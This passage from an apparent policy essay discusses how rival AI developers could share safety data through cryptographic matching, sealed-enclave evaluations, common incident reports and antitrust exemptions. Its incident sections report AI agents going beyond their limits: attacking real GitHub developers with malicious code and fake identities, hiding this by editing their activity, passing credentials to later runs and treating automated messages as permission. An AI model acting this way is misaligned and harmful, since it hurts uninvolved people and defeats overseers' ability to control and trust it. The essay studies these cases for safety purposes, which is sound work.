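2. B raises these to the power of 5, gets 19 and 2, and sends them back in the same order.
3. B raises its own numbers, 8 and 12, to the power of 5. It gets 16 and 18 and sends them to A in random order.
4. A raises these to the power of 3 and gets 2 and 13.
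5. A compares the two results and finds that 2 appears in both. It was the second number on A's list, so A knows that both companies have the 8.

| Identifier | On whose list | After the owner's power | After both powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | A | 10 | 19 |
| 8 | A | 6 | **2** |
| 8 | B | 16 | **2** |
| 12 | B | 18 | 13 |

A never sees the 12 and B never sees the 5. With numbers this small, either company could try every possible power until it found the other's secret. In practice, the companies first turn each identifier into a number with hundreds of digits, and no publicly known method can then find the secret power in a reasonable time.

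If B returned A's numbers in random order, A would learn only how many identifiers they had in common. This could be a good first step for two developers deciding whether a more detailed conversation is worthwhile.

Company A can still test a guess by adding it to its own list. But Company B can see how many numbers A sends, so the companies can agree on a maximum. That would stop A from trying all 4.3 billion addresses, but not from checking a few hundred that interest it.

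### What two developers could usefully match

Lists of suspected attackers suit this method because many companies record the same kinds of identifiers. But meaningful matches are harder to get, because many people can share an internet address and careful attackers change theirs often.

Attack patterns are even harder to compare, because private set intersection finds only exact matches. If an attacker changes one word of a jailbreak, the two versions won't match. The developers could instead label each attack with its technique, such as hiding a request in a poem, and match the labels. But there might be only a few hundred labels, so a developer could put them all on its own list and learn everything on the other's.

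Matching the causes of accidents could also be useful. All four cases that Anthropic found happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. If another developer had run into trouble with the same partner's tests, a match on the partner's name could have alerted both developers to a common cause.

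In that case, though, a phone call would have been simpler. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have a confidential channel for warnings, so they need private set intersection mainly for long lists they could not send each other openly, such as identifiers of customers they only slightly suspect.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

Evaluation results raise a different problem because the evaluator wants to keep its questions secret and the developer its model's weights. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they protected only the weights.

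A trusted execution environment, also called a secure enclave, can keep both secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a pilot from 2024 by staff from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is a government body that tests advanced AI models, and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. They used OpenMined's program PySyft and an NVIDIA H100 processor in Microsoft's cloud. A test runs as follows:

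1. The developer and the evaluator each provide a fake version of their secret that has the same format as the real one.
2. A researcher uses the fakes to write the test program, and states which results it will release and to whom.
3. Both organisations read the program and approve it.
4. The hardware produces a signed record of the software it is running. Each organisation can check that this is the software it approved.
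5. The real model and test questions travel to the sealed environment in encrypted form. The program runs, the results go to the people entitled to them, and the environment shuts down and erases what is left.

The pilot used public stand-ins for the secret model and the secret test. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose largest version has 1.5 billion weights. The test was five rows from a public set of biology questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

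This suggests that the main cost is staff time. Half an hour on an H100 would cost about two dollars, at four dollars an hour. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the sealed environment itself at less than 5%.

In August 2026, Google announced tests in which the evaluator and the developer both had real secrets to protect. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that external evaluations used to require either the evaluator to hand over its questions or the developer to hand over its weights. Google had relied on contracts and promises not to record the questions, and the new system added a technical safeguard.

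OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two sets of tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilots |
| --- | --- | --- |
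| Model | GPT-2, standing in for Anthropic's own models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Test | Five rows of public biology data | Unreleased questions from MLCommons and Singapore's institute |
| What the evaluator could see | The model's design, which was already public, and the results | Not the model's weights |
| What the developer could see | The program it approved | Not the questions or the model's answers |
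| Time or cost | 28 minutes, about a minute of it for transfer and computing | Not given in the announcements |

The pilots show that a company will put a commercial model through such a test, which the 2024 trial could not show. They are weaker evidence that the method is ready for the most capable models, which run on many processors at once. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between those processors could reveal how a model works, and they list earlier attacks that extracted information from sealed processors.

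The evaluators also have to trust whoever confirms that the hardware is genuine. In the 2024 pilot, Microsoft and NVIDIA confirmed this, and neither was a party to the test. In 2026, Google supplied both the model and the cloud. A rival might insist on another company's cloud, or at least on an independent check.

Secure multi-party computation could in principle do the same job without special hardware. But a language model performs millions or billions of multiplications for each word it generates, and the parties would have to exchange data at every layer of the network. This would make a test with thousands of questions far too slow on a large model.

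NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's data, and plans to use the results to develop voluntary standards. If such tests become routine, developers could run them on each other's unreleased models, which the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic did not cover.

### When the score is the secret

In a test between competitors, the program should release only a score, so that nobody can use the model's answers to distill it. But even the score of an unreleased model can be a commercial secret.

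The program could release even less. Suppose the developers agree that a model is worrying if it scores above 50% on a test of its ability to help with biological weapons. The program could then report only whether a model scored above that threshold. If a model scored 62%, rival developers would learn that it was above 50%, but not by how much.

The developers would have to fix the threshold in advance, because someone who could ask again with different thresholds could find the exact score by halving the range each time. If scores are whole percentages, seven questions would be enough, since there are 101 possible scores and seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish $2^7 = 128$ possibilities.

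Five developers could also ask whether any of their models had passed a test for a dangerous ability. If one had, the other four would know that the ability now existed and could prepare their safeguards. They might also guess whose model it was, since people in the industry have some idea of who is ahead. A developer close to releasing a model might refuse to answer for that reason alone.

The scores also have to be comparable. A model may do much better if it has internet access, more attempts or fewer safeguards, so rival developers would need to agree on these details before they could learn much from a comparison. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a government network whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, works on shared evaluation methods. In July it published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

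### The UK institute's July incident

A good incident report can contain information that a number cannot, as a test that went wrong at UK AISI shows. In July 2026, the institute was measuring how well seven AI models could break into computers by asking each to find a protected piece of data in a small simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the tests 122 times, deliberately leaving internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking off.

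On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team found that a copy of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was attacking people who had nothing to do with the test. Staff had stopped all the runs within about an hour.

*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the attack began. The model first tried to solve the task within the rules and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It searched there for the project it thought the machine downloaded software from, and found one that belonged to unrelated developers.

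The model submitted malicious code to this project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said several cases had come close to causing it.

### One event, three counts

UK AISI treated all of this as one security incident involving 10 of the 122 runs. It listed 19 actions that went beyond the test but stressed that these were not separate incidents, since most came from one long attack by a single agent.

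Suppose this event was the one incident company D reported in the earlier example. D could have reported 10 or 19 instead, depending on whether it counted runs or actions. The total for the five companies would then have been 24 or 33 rather than 15. A secure sum would have calculated any of these totals correctly, but none of the companies could have seen why the total was so high.

A rate would also mislead. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. But the runs affected one another. One agent left messages on GitHub with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an agent that deliberately published its login details so that later agents could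 use them. The 21% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often a fresh copy of the model would misbehave.

The other details are more useful to a developer that runs similar tests.

| What UK AISI disclosed | What another developer could do |
| --- | --- |
| Internet access was on so that the models could download tools | Allow connections only to the sites a test needs |
| In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed | Check that every test has a solution within its rules |
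| General security monitoring raised the alarm, because nothing was watching the test itself | Monitor each test as it runs |
| Nobody had told the models not to use the internet connection to deceive people | State the limits, and enforce them in case the model ignores them |
| Later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind | Stop runs from communicating, and check for links between them |

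The report also warns against assuming that correcting the faulty instructions would solve the problem. Those instructions made the task very hard to solve within the rules, but the institute found that the model misbehaved in some runs even when it had the instructions it needed.

### What the model was thinking

Another clue is a passage in the model's written reasoning, quoted by iTnews, in which it decided that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". It still seems to have concluded that the developers it was attacking were part of the test.

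Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for UK AISI by rebuilding the test as a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 again often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but the problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5.

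Someone who monitors an AI agent by reading its reasoning might see that the model believes its victims are imaginary and dismiss the attack as harmless role-play. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. Another developer could not have arrived at that advice from a count of incidents.

In October, UK AISI published a shorter account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. That is probably the safest lesson for other developers, even though Constantin reports that Anthropic's newer models started the same attack far less often when the company replayed the scenario.

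UK AISI turned attacks like this one into a test for another company's model, which is the best evidence for the value of such detail. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models difficult hacking tasks, with other language models simulating the internet. GPT-6 Astra attempted complete attacks on unrelated projects more often than two earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities and sometimes made harmless contributions before malicious ones. It often asked for permission and then treated an automated message as approval.

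To build that test, the researchers needed to know how a model had chosen its target and what it had done to get its code accepted, but they did not need Mythos 5's weights. This suggests that a developer could tell its rivals a lot about an accident without giving away its most valuable secret, though doing so would still reveal something about what its model can do.

### What a common report could contain

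Developers have no agreed format for such accounts. UK AISI reported runs and actions, while Anthropic reported cases and the number of records it had searched. In 2025, the OECD proposed a common framework for reporting AI incidents, but it does not settle how rival developers should describe a failed sandbox or count connected runs. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports, so they miss failures that companies keep to themselves.

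The Frontier Model Forum advises governments to define reportable incidents precisely and to avoid deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The UK incident supports both points. The institute published its first report a week after discovering the attack, but its study of the model's behaviour took almost three months.

A common format for incident reports could have two parts. The first would be a short form with fixed fields: which safeguards were on, whether the model had internet access, how many runs were involved and whether they were connected, and how staff discovered the problem. Developers could file it within days and add up the fields across companies with a secure sum. The second part would be a written account of what happened and why, which they would send later to safety staff at the other companies. It could leave out customers' names and details of the model's design,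 but it would have to describe the model's actions in order to show where a safeguard could have stopped them.

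## Does antitrust law prevent such sharing?

American antitrust law probably does not stop AI developers from sharing jailbreaks, incident reports and most evaluation results, provided they leave out prices and launch plans. It is a much more serious obstacle to an agreement to delay a release. Many cases in between are uncertain, partly because the enforcement agencies have withdrawn guidance that company lawyers used to rely on. European law works differently but leads to similar results.

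### Agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. Felstead describes two tests for this. Agreements to fix prices or divide up a market are illegal per se, meaning a court will condemn them without asking why the companies made them. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

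A rule-of-reason case has up to three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or making products worse. The companies can then try to show that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

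An antitrust suit over ordinary safety sharing should rarely get past the first step, where the plaintiff must show harm to competition. Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. Both products become safer, and each company can still set its own prices, release what it likes and try to win the other's customers, so a plaintiff would probably struggle to show any harm.

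Losing a case would be expensive, though. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs who win normally recover three times their losses. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise against an exchange that is very probably legal.

### When exchanging information is illegal

Competitors can break the law by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told each other, on request, the latest prices they had charged or quoted to particular customers. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal because it stabilised prices in a market with relatively few sellers. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), however, the Court said that exchanging information can also make markets more efficient, so it is not illegal per se. Its legality depends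 on the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged.

A federal appeals court explained this in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), when it let a lawsuit go ahead against 14 oil companies accused of sharing detailed salary data. The court considered current data more dangerous than old data, and figures for individual companies more dangerous than averages. It was also more suspicious when companies kept the data among themselves instead of publishing it, and when they met to discuss the results.

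Several of these points would count against AI developers. Few companies train frontier models, and a useful warning about a new attack is recent, specific and secret. But the subject of the information counts strongly in their favour, because a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a virus does not help a competitor decide what to charge.

### An intermediary gives no immunity

The oil companies in *Todd* had used a consultant to process their data, but the case still went ahead. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, an Indiana company that collects data from competing meat processors and sells them reports comparing their results. According to the complaint, the participating processors accounted for more than 90% of American broiler chicken sales and used the reports to raise prices and hold back supply.

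Agri Stats left the processors' names out of its reports. The Justice Department alleged that processors could still identify one another because there were few of them and the figures were detailed. It also objected that Agri Stats sold the reports to processors but not to the businesses that bought their meat. Agri Stats denied breaking the law, and in 2024 a judge refused to dismiss the case.

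The department remains interested in such arrangements. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that it recently gave courts its views in two cases involving a third-party benchmarking service, including one about turkey producers in March 2026. In April, Omeed Assefi, the department's acting antitrust chief, raised the same concern about AI. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but did not want companies to break the rules on sharing information and collaborating.

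An algorithm can play the same role as a consultant. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords using confidential data from competing landlords. Landlords could benefit from their rivals' records without seeing them, because the software used those records to calculate rents. Federated learning would not have solved this problem, because a jointly trained rent-setting model could still help landlords raise rents together even if each kept its records on its own computers.

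### What a federated design changes

Secure aggregation protects trade secrets better than it protects against an antitrust claim. It helps against such a claim if the secrets are commercially sensitive, because a company cannot adjust its plans to rival figures it never sees. But a court would also look at what the companies could do with the joint result.

The content of the data therefore matters more than the method of sharing. The table lists the likely concerns for exchanges AI developers might consider.

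| What developers share | Main antitrust concern | How to reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks and ways to block them | Very little | Keep business information out of the same channel |
| Lists of suspicious accounts | Rivals jointly refusing to serve a customer | Let each developer decide separately whether to block an account |
| Incident counts | Working out how well a particular rival is doing | Release only totals, after a delay |
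| Scores for unreleased models | Learning what a rival will sell, and when | Report only whether a model passed a threshold, and only to safety staff |
| A jointly trained guardrail | Developers no longer competing on safeguards, or shutting others out | Leave each developer free to change or drop it, and let others join on fair terms |

A joint guardrail needs particular care because it could become an industry standard, and companies have used safety standards against competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed the annual meeting of an American fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of its model electrical code. The steel makers argued that plastic pipes were a fire hazard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the companies could not escape antitrust liability by saying they were trying to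 influence the governments that adopted the code.

A similar problem could arise if a few large developers made their joint guardrail a condition of doing business and refused to let smaller ones use it. Even without excluding anyone, they could do harm by agreeing not to offer stronger safeguards than the joint one, because customers would lose the benefit of competition on safety.

Cryptography may make it harder for innocent companies to defend themselves, because they cannot show a court what they exchanged if the system was built to hide it. MELLODDY's ledger recorded which computations had run, and similar records would let AI developers show that they had computed only the agreed results.

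### The guidance that disappeared

For almost 30 years, companies had rough guidelines for sharing data with little antitrust risk. The guidelines came from statements on health care that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in the 1990s, but lawyers in other industries used them too. Under the 1996 version, the agencies would not normally challenge an exchange of price or cost data if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, each published figure drew on at least five companies, no company supplied more than 25% of any figure, and nobody could identify a company's data from the results.

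These conditions applied to prices and costs, so incident counts never needed to meet them. Still, they show how hard it is for a small group to produce a properly anonymous figure. In the earlier example, five developers had 3, 0, 7, 1 and 4 incidents. Five is just enough to meet the minimum number of companies, but one developer accounts for 47% of the incidents and another for 27%.

The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July. The department argued that the statements were outdated, partly because modern software can draw conclusions from old or combined data that people could not. The attacks on joint models described earlier give this argument some support.

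In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. The guidelines had described two safety zones in which the agencies would not normally object to a collaboration. The first covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, a limit the members of the Frontier Model Forum would probably have exceeded. The second covered joint research if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work, and the developers might have qualified by pointing to xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies. A collaboration outside the zones could still be legal, but its lawyers had to analyse it in more detail.

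Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against that withdrawal. In February 2026, the two agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines and asked specifically about "information and data sharing". In FTC material on the inquiry, Ferguson says the withdrawal left millions of businesses "in the dark". The comment period closed on 24 April. CEI, a free-market think tank, was among those urging the agencies to make it easier for AI companies to share information.

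By early August the agencies had issued no guidance on sharing information about AI risks, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Antitrust experts were still asking for such guidance in November, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

### Asking permission and giving notice

Developers can still ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department examines a specific plan and says whether it currently intends to challenge it. In October 2014 the department used this procedure to clear a platform, run by the security company CyberPoint, on which companies would share data about cyber-attacks. A favorable review does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, but it would make a lawsuit less likely to succeed.

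The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that a court will judge a qualifying joint research project under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. Felstead notes that the Act covers experiments, testing prototypes and exchanging research information, but not agreements to restrict output.

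Just Security argues that neither procedure suits AI safety well, because reviews often take months and researchers who discover an urgent flaw have no time to set up a formal venture. This objection is fair for emergency warnings but much weaker for federated learning, which needs a written agreement, an audit and a fixed set of members before training can start. Developers planning a joint guardrail could request a review while still agreeing on labels.

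### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies once worried that antitrust law might also prevent them from sharing information about cyber-attacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to such sharing. They explained that this information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The same is true of a list of jailbreaks.

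The statement could not protect companies from private lawsuits or state law, so Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyber threat, share defences against it or help each other deal with it, provided they do so for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption does not cover price-fixing or similar conduct.

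Some AI safety data may already fall under this Act. If someone tries to break into a developer's servers to steal model weights, the attacker's internet addresses are clearly information about a cyber threat. It is less clear whether the Act covers a jailbreak that produces instructions for making a weapon, since nobody has broken into a computer. Felstead sees some merit in reading the Act to cover sharing between AI developers, but would prefer Congress to say so explicitly.

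The Act is also an unreliable basis for sharing at present. Its original ten-year term ended in 2025, and it has since lapsed and been revived for short periods. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported in November that it will expire again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The House version of the annual defence bill contained a ten-year extension, but the Senate version did not.

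The dispute has little to do with antitrust. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will accept a long-term renewal only if it includes a provision on free speech. Starks reports that 35 business groups have asked for the ten-year extension, arguing that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it. Until Congress agrees, developers have to plan for lapses in the exemption.

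### The bill of July 2026

In July 2026, two senators and two representatives, from both parties, introduced a bill that would create a similar exemption for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers six risks:

- A hostile country, or a company it controls, steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
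- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health.
- AI makes it substantially harder for the people responsible to monitor, control or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates one of these dangers.
- Someone could gain unauthorised access to AI and thereby create one of these dangers or serve a hostile country.

A detailed report on an agent that escaped from its sandbox and deceived its monitors would probably fall under the fourth risk, but a report on a chatbot that encouraged a user's delusions would not. The bill therefore has the same gap as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.

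The bill treats sharing information differently from agreeing to hold back a model.

| | Sharing information or help | Delaying or limiting AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted purpose | Only to deal with a covered risk | Only to reduce a covered risk |
| Notice to the Justice Department | None | In writing, beforehand |
| Explicit exclusion of price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges of price data | Yes | No |
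| Who must prove that the exemption applies | The companies | The companies |

The companies would have to prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk. The bill allows other purposes to make up only an insubstantial part of what they do. A company that receives information must also use it for security and have reasonable controls to limit other uses.

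Developers could find it hard to prove an exclusive purpose. A joint guardrail against biological weapons would probably qualify, but one that also blocked scams and gambling might not. Companies that share evidence of distillation want to keep their customers as well as protect national security, and a plaintiff could argue that this commercial motive is more than insubstantial. Developers might therefore hesitate to share even with the exemption.

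Under the bill, companies planning a joint delay must tell the Justice Department which risk they are addressing and what they intend to restrict, but they do not need its approval. The department could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their purpose. It could also do so if they acted in good faith but the delay was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall, perhaps by giving a less careful developer time to take the lead.

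The notices would stay secret from the public, which protects information about dangerous flaws. But customers and smaller rivals might never learn that several developers had agreed to hold back products, which would make the agreement hard for them to challenge.

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, September 2026) reported that senators had also tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the defence bill.

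### Sharing a warning and agreeing to wait

Antitrust law is a much bigger problem for joint delays because companies that agree not to release products restrict output. The Supreme Court ordinarily condemns such agreements per se. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares several versions of a scheme in which developers stop work on a kind of model after one of them fails a safety test.

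If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to pause together is the riskiest option. A middle option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. That is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. Felstead points out that the commitments and checks that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

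Safety may not be an acceptable defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had assumed in the Sherman Act that competition is good for the public, and courts may not decide otherwise for one industry. A court might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but a developer could hardly count on it.

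This case threatens data sharing much less. The engineers had to justify a rule that stopped them from competing on price. Developers that exchange jailbreaks have not agreed to stop competing on anything, so they may not have to justify the exchange.

In practice, sharing safety information can still become mixed up with coordinating releases. Suppose a developer warns its rivals that an unreleased model can design a dangerous virus, and two of them then postpone their own releases. If each decided independently, neither has broken the law. But if they also discussed launch dates, a plaintiff could use that discussion and the matching delays as evidence of a secret agreement. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping product managers out of the safety channel and each recording the reasons for its release decisions.

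Felstead's cleanest solution for pauses is a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross a defined danger threshold, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired with each other. Data sharing does not need such a drastic law.

### How much does the law really deter?

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. The most direct evidence is congressional testimony from Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director. According to Just Security, he said antitrust law had made the Forum's members cautious even about discussing ways to spot distillation, and that they had not yet talked about stopping it. Just Security adds that employees of leading developers often say in private that their lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central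 reason they do not collaborate more.

This evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. Meserole represents the companies. Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane, who wrote the Just Security article, had developed a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which then advised the bill's sponsors. They may still be right, but neither they nor Felstead cite a case in which anyone sued AI developers for sharing safety data. A company that does not want to help its rivals can also use legal advice as an excuse.

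Meserole's distinction between identifying distillation and countering it also makes legal sense. Companies can identify it by comparing technical evidence, and Bloomberg Law reported in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had begun to do so. Countering it might mean all three agreeing to cut off the same customers, which could be an illegal boycott. The law seems to have slowed the sharing of evidence and blocked joint action against customers, so Just Security goes too far in saying that American companies are not working together to stop distillation.

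Miller, another lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. The developers' conduct supports this view, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and the Forum's members exchange jailbreaks, all without an AI exemption.

Officials have been hostile to a broad antitrust exemption for AI companies. MLex's *US DOJ's Slater sees no antitrust exemption for AI firms* reported that in 2025 Gail Slater, then the Justice Department's antitrust chief, rejected an exemption on national security grounds. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for an exemption so that developers could slow down together, FTC chair Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations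 and an exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes him as warning that such rules would protect established companies from challengers. The administration took a similar position a month later, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce found that most of its antitrust experts also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that if agencies accepted safety as an excuse for reducing competition, they would soon face demands to accept many other social goals.

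But the Chamber had asked about coordinating the release of new capabilities, and Ferguson was responding to a proposal for a slowdown. Their objections apply much less to sharing incident reports. The agencies could probably remove most of the legal uncertainty about such sharing with a short statement like the one from 2014, which they could issue without waiting for Congress. If developers still shared little afterwards, rivalry would be a more likely explanation than antitrust concerns.

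### European rules and the drug companies

AI developers that sell in Europe also have to follow Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements and looser forms of coordination that have the aim or effect of restricting competition. If a company listens to a rival's confidential plans and does not object, the authorities may presume it used them. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

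Article 101 allows an agreement that restricts competition if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. This lets companies argue that technical progress justifies a restriction, but they have to prove it.

The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, have a chapter on exchanging information. They treat an exchange of future prices as a restriction of competition by its nature, and are similarly strict about future product characteristics that matter to consumers. An AI developer that described an unreleased model's abilities to its rivals could fall under this rule. The guidelines recommend limiting exchanges to what the project needs, combining or delaying sensitive figures, and using an independent trustee or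 a "clean team", a small group of staff not involved in commercial decisions. They also warn that companies can collude through a third party.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros for colluding with Daimler on systems that clean diesel emissions. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the others. The carmakers could have cleaned the exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, but had assured each other that they would not compete on this. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, including joint development of software that controls the cleaning fluid. By analogy, AI developers could build a guardrail together but could not agree not to exceed the legal minimum.

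The drug companies in MELLODDY worked under these ordinary rules, and many of the steps they took to protect trade secrets also helped them comply with competition law. They shared laboratory data but not prices or sales. They hid the names of their target proteins, so companies could not learn which drugs their rivals might sell in future. Each company also decided for itself which molecules to pursue, using its private head.

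People in the drug industry call such work "pre-competitive" because it happens before companies have products to compete with. The label has no legal force, but it is reasonable, because a molecule in an early test is many years from the market and will probably never reach it. An AI developer's evaluation results, by contrast, may describe a model that goes on sale within weeks.

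## Why would rivals take part, and whom would they trust to run it?

Drug companies join shared training projects because each gets a better model for its own research. AI developers have less reason to report their failures, because competitors learn from them while the reporting company may face bad press, a lawsuit or an investigation. AI developers would also need an operator they all trust. METR comes closest to filling that role so far, because four rival developers gave it private information in early 2026. However, those companies could leave without explanation and remove evidence from what METR published.

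### Who gains from a contribution

A drug company that contributes its data to a joint model also improves its own copy, because the shared trunk gets better at describing the kinds of molecules the company works on. An AI developer already knows about its own failure, so it learns nothing by reporting it. It gains only from other companies' reports, and unless a rule prevented this, it could read those without filing any.

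Reporting also has drawbacks for companies. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that details of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models alarmed the field and drew public attention to the risk of a catastrophe. The European Commission's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic followed the companies' own disclosures.

Concern for reputation can push companies towards openness, though rivals may be more willing to match each other's promises than to open their records. After the attack, Anthropic said it would admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". But NPR reports that many safety researchers found the programme OpenAI announced in November far more limited than Altman had promised.

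Developers also have a common interest in preventing disasters, but each would still prefer the others to do the reporting.

### Free-riding between two companies

Free-riding means benefiting from others' contributions without making any. Suppose companies A and B have each had a failure that the other could learn from. A company gains 5 from receiving a report and loses 3 from filing one. The table shows A's result first and B's second.

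| | B reports | B stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A reports** | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| **A stays silent** | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B reports, A gets 5 by staying silent and 2 by reporting. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by staying silent and −3 by reporting. A is better off silent either way, and so is B. Both therefore stay silent and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had reported.

The companies may do better if they face the same choice every quarter. Suppose each reports as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other stays silent. If a company values each quarter's result at a fraction $\delta$ of the previous quarter's, steady reporting is worth

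$$2 + 2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{2}{1-\delta}$$

A company that stays silent gets 5 once and nothing afterwards. Reporting is at least as good if $2/(1-\delta) \ge 5$, or $\delta \ge 0.6$. Companies that expect to deal with each other for years could easily meet this condition.

However, this only works if B notices when A hides a failure, and B cannot tell a quarter in which A hid a failure from one in which A had none. Drug companies have less of this problem, because a company that sends no updates is plainly not taking part.

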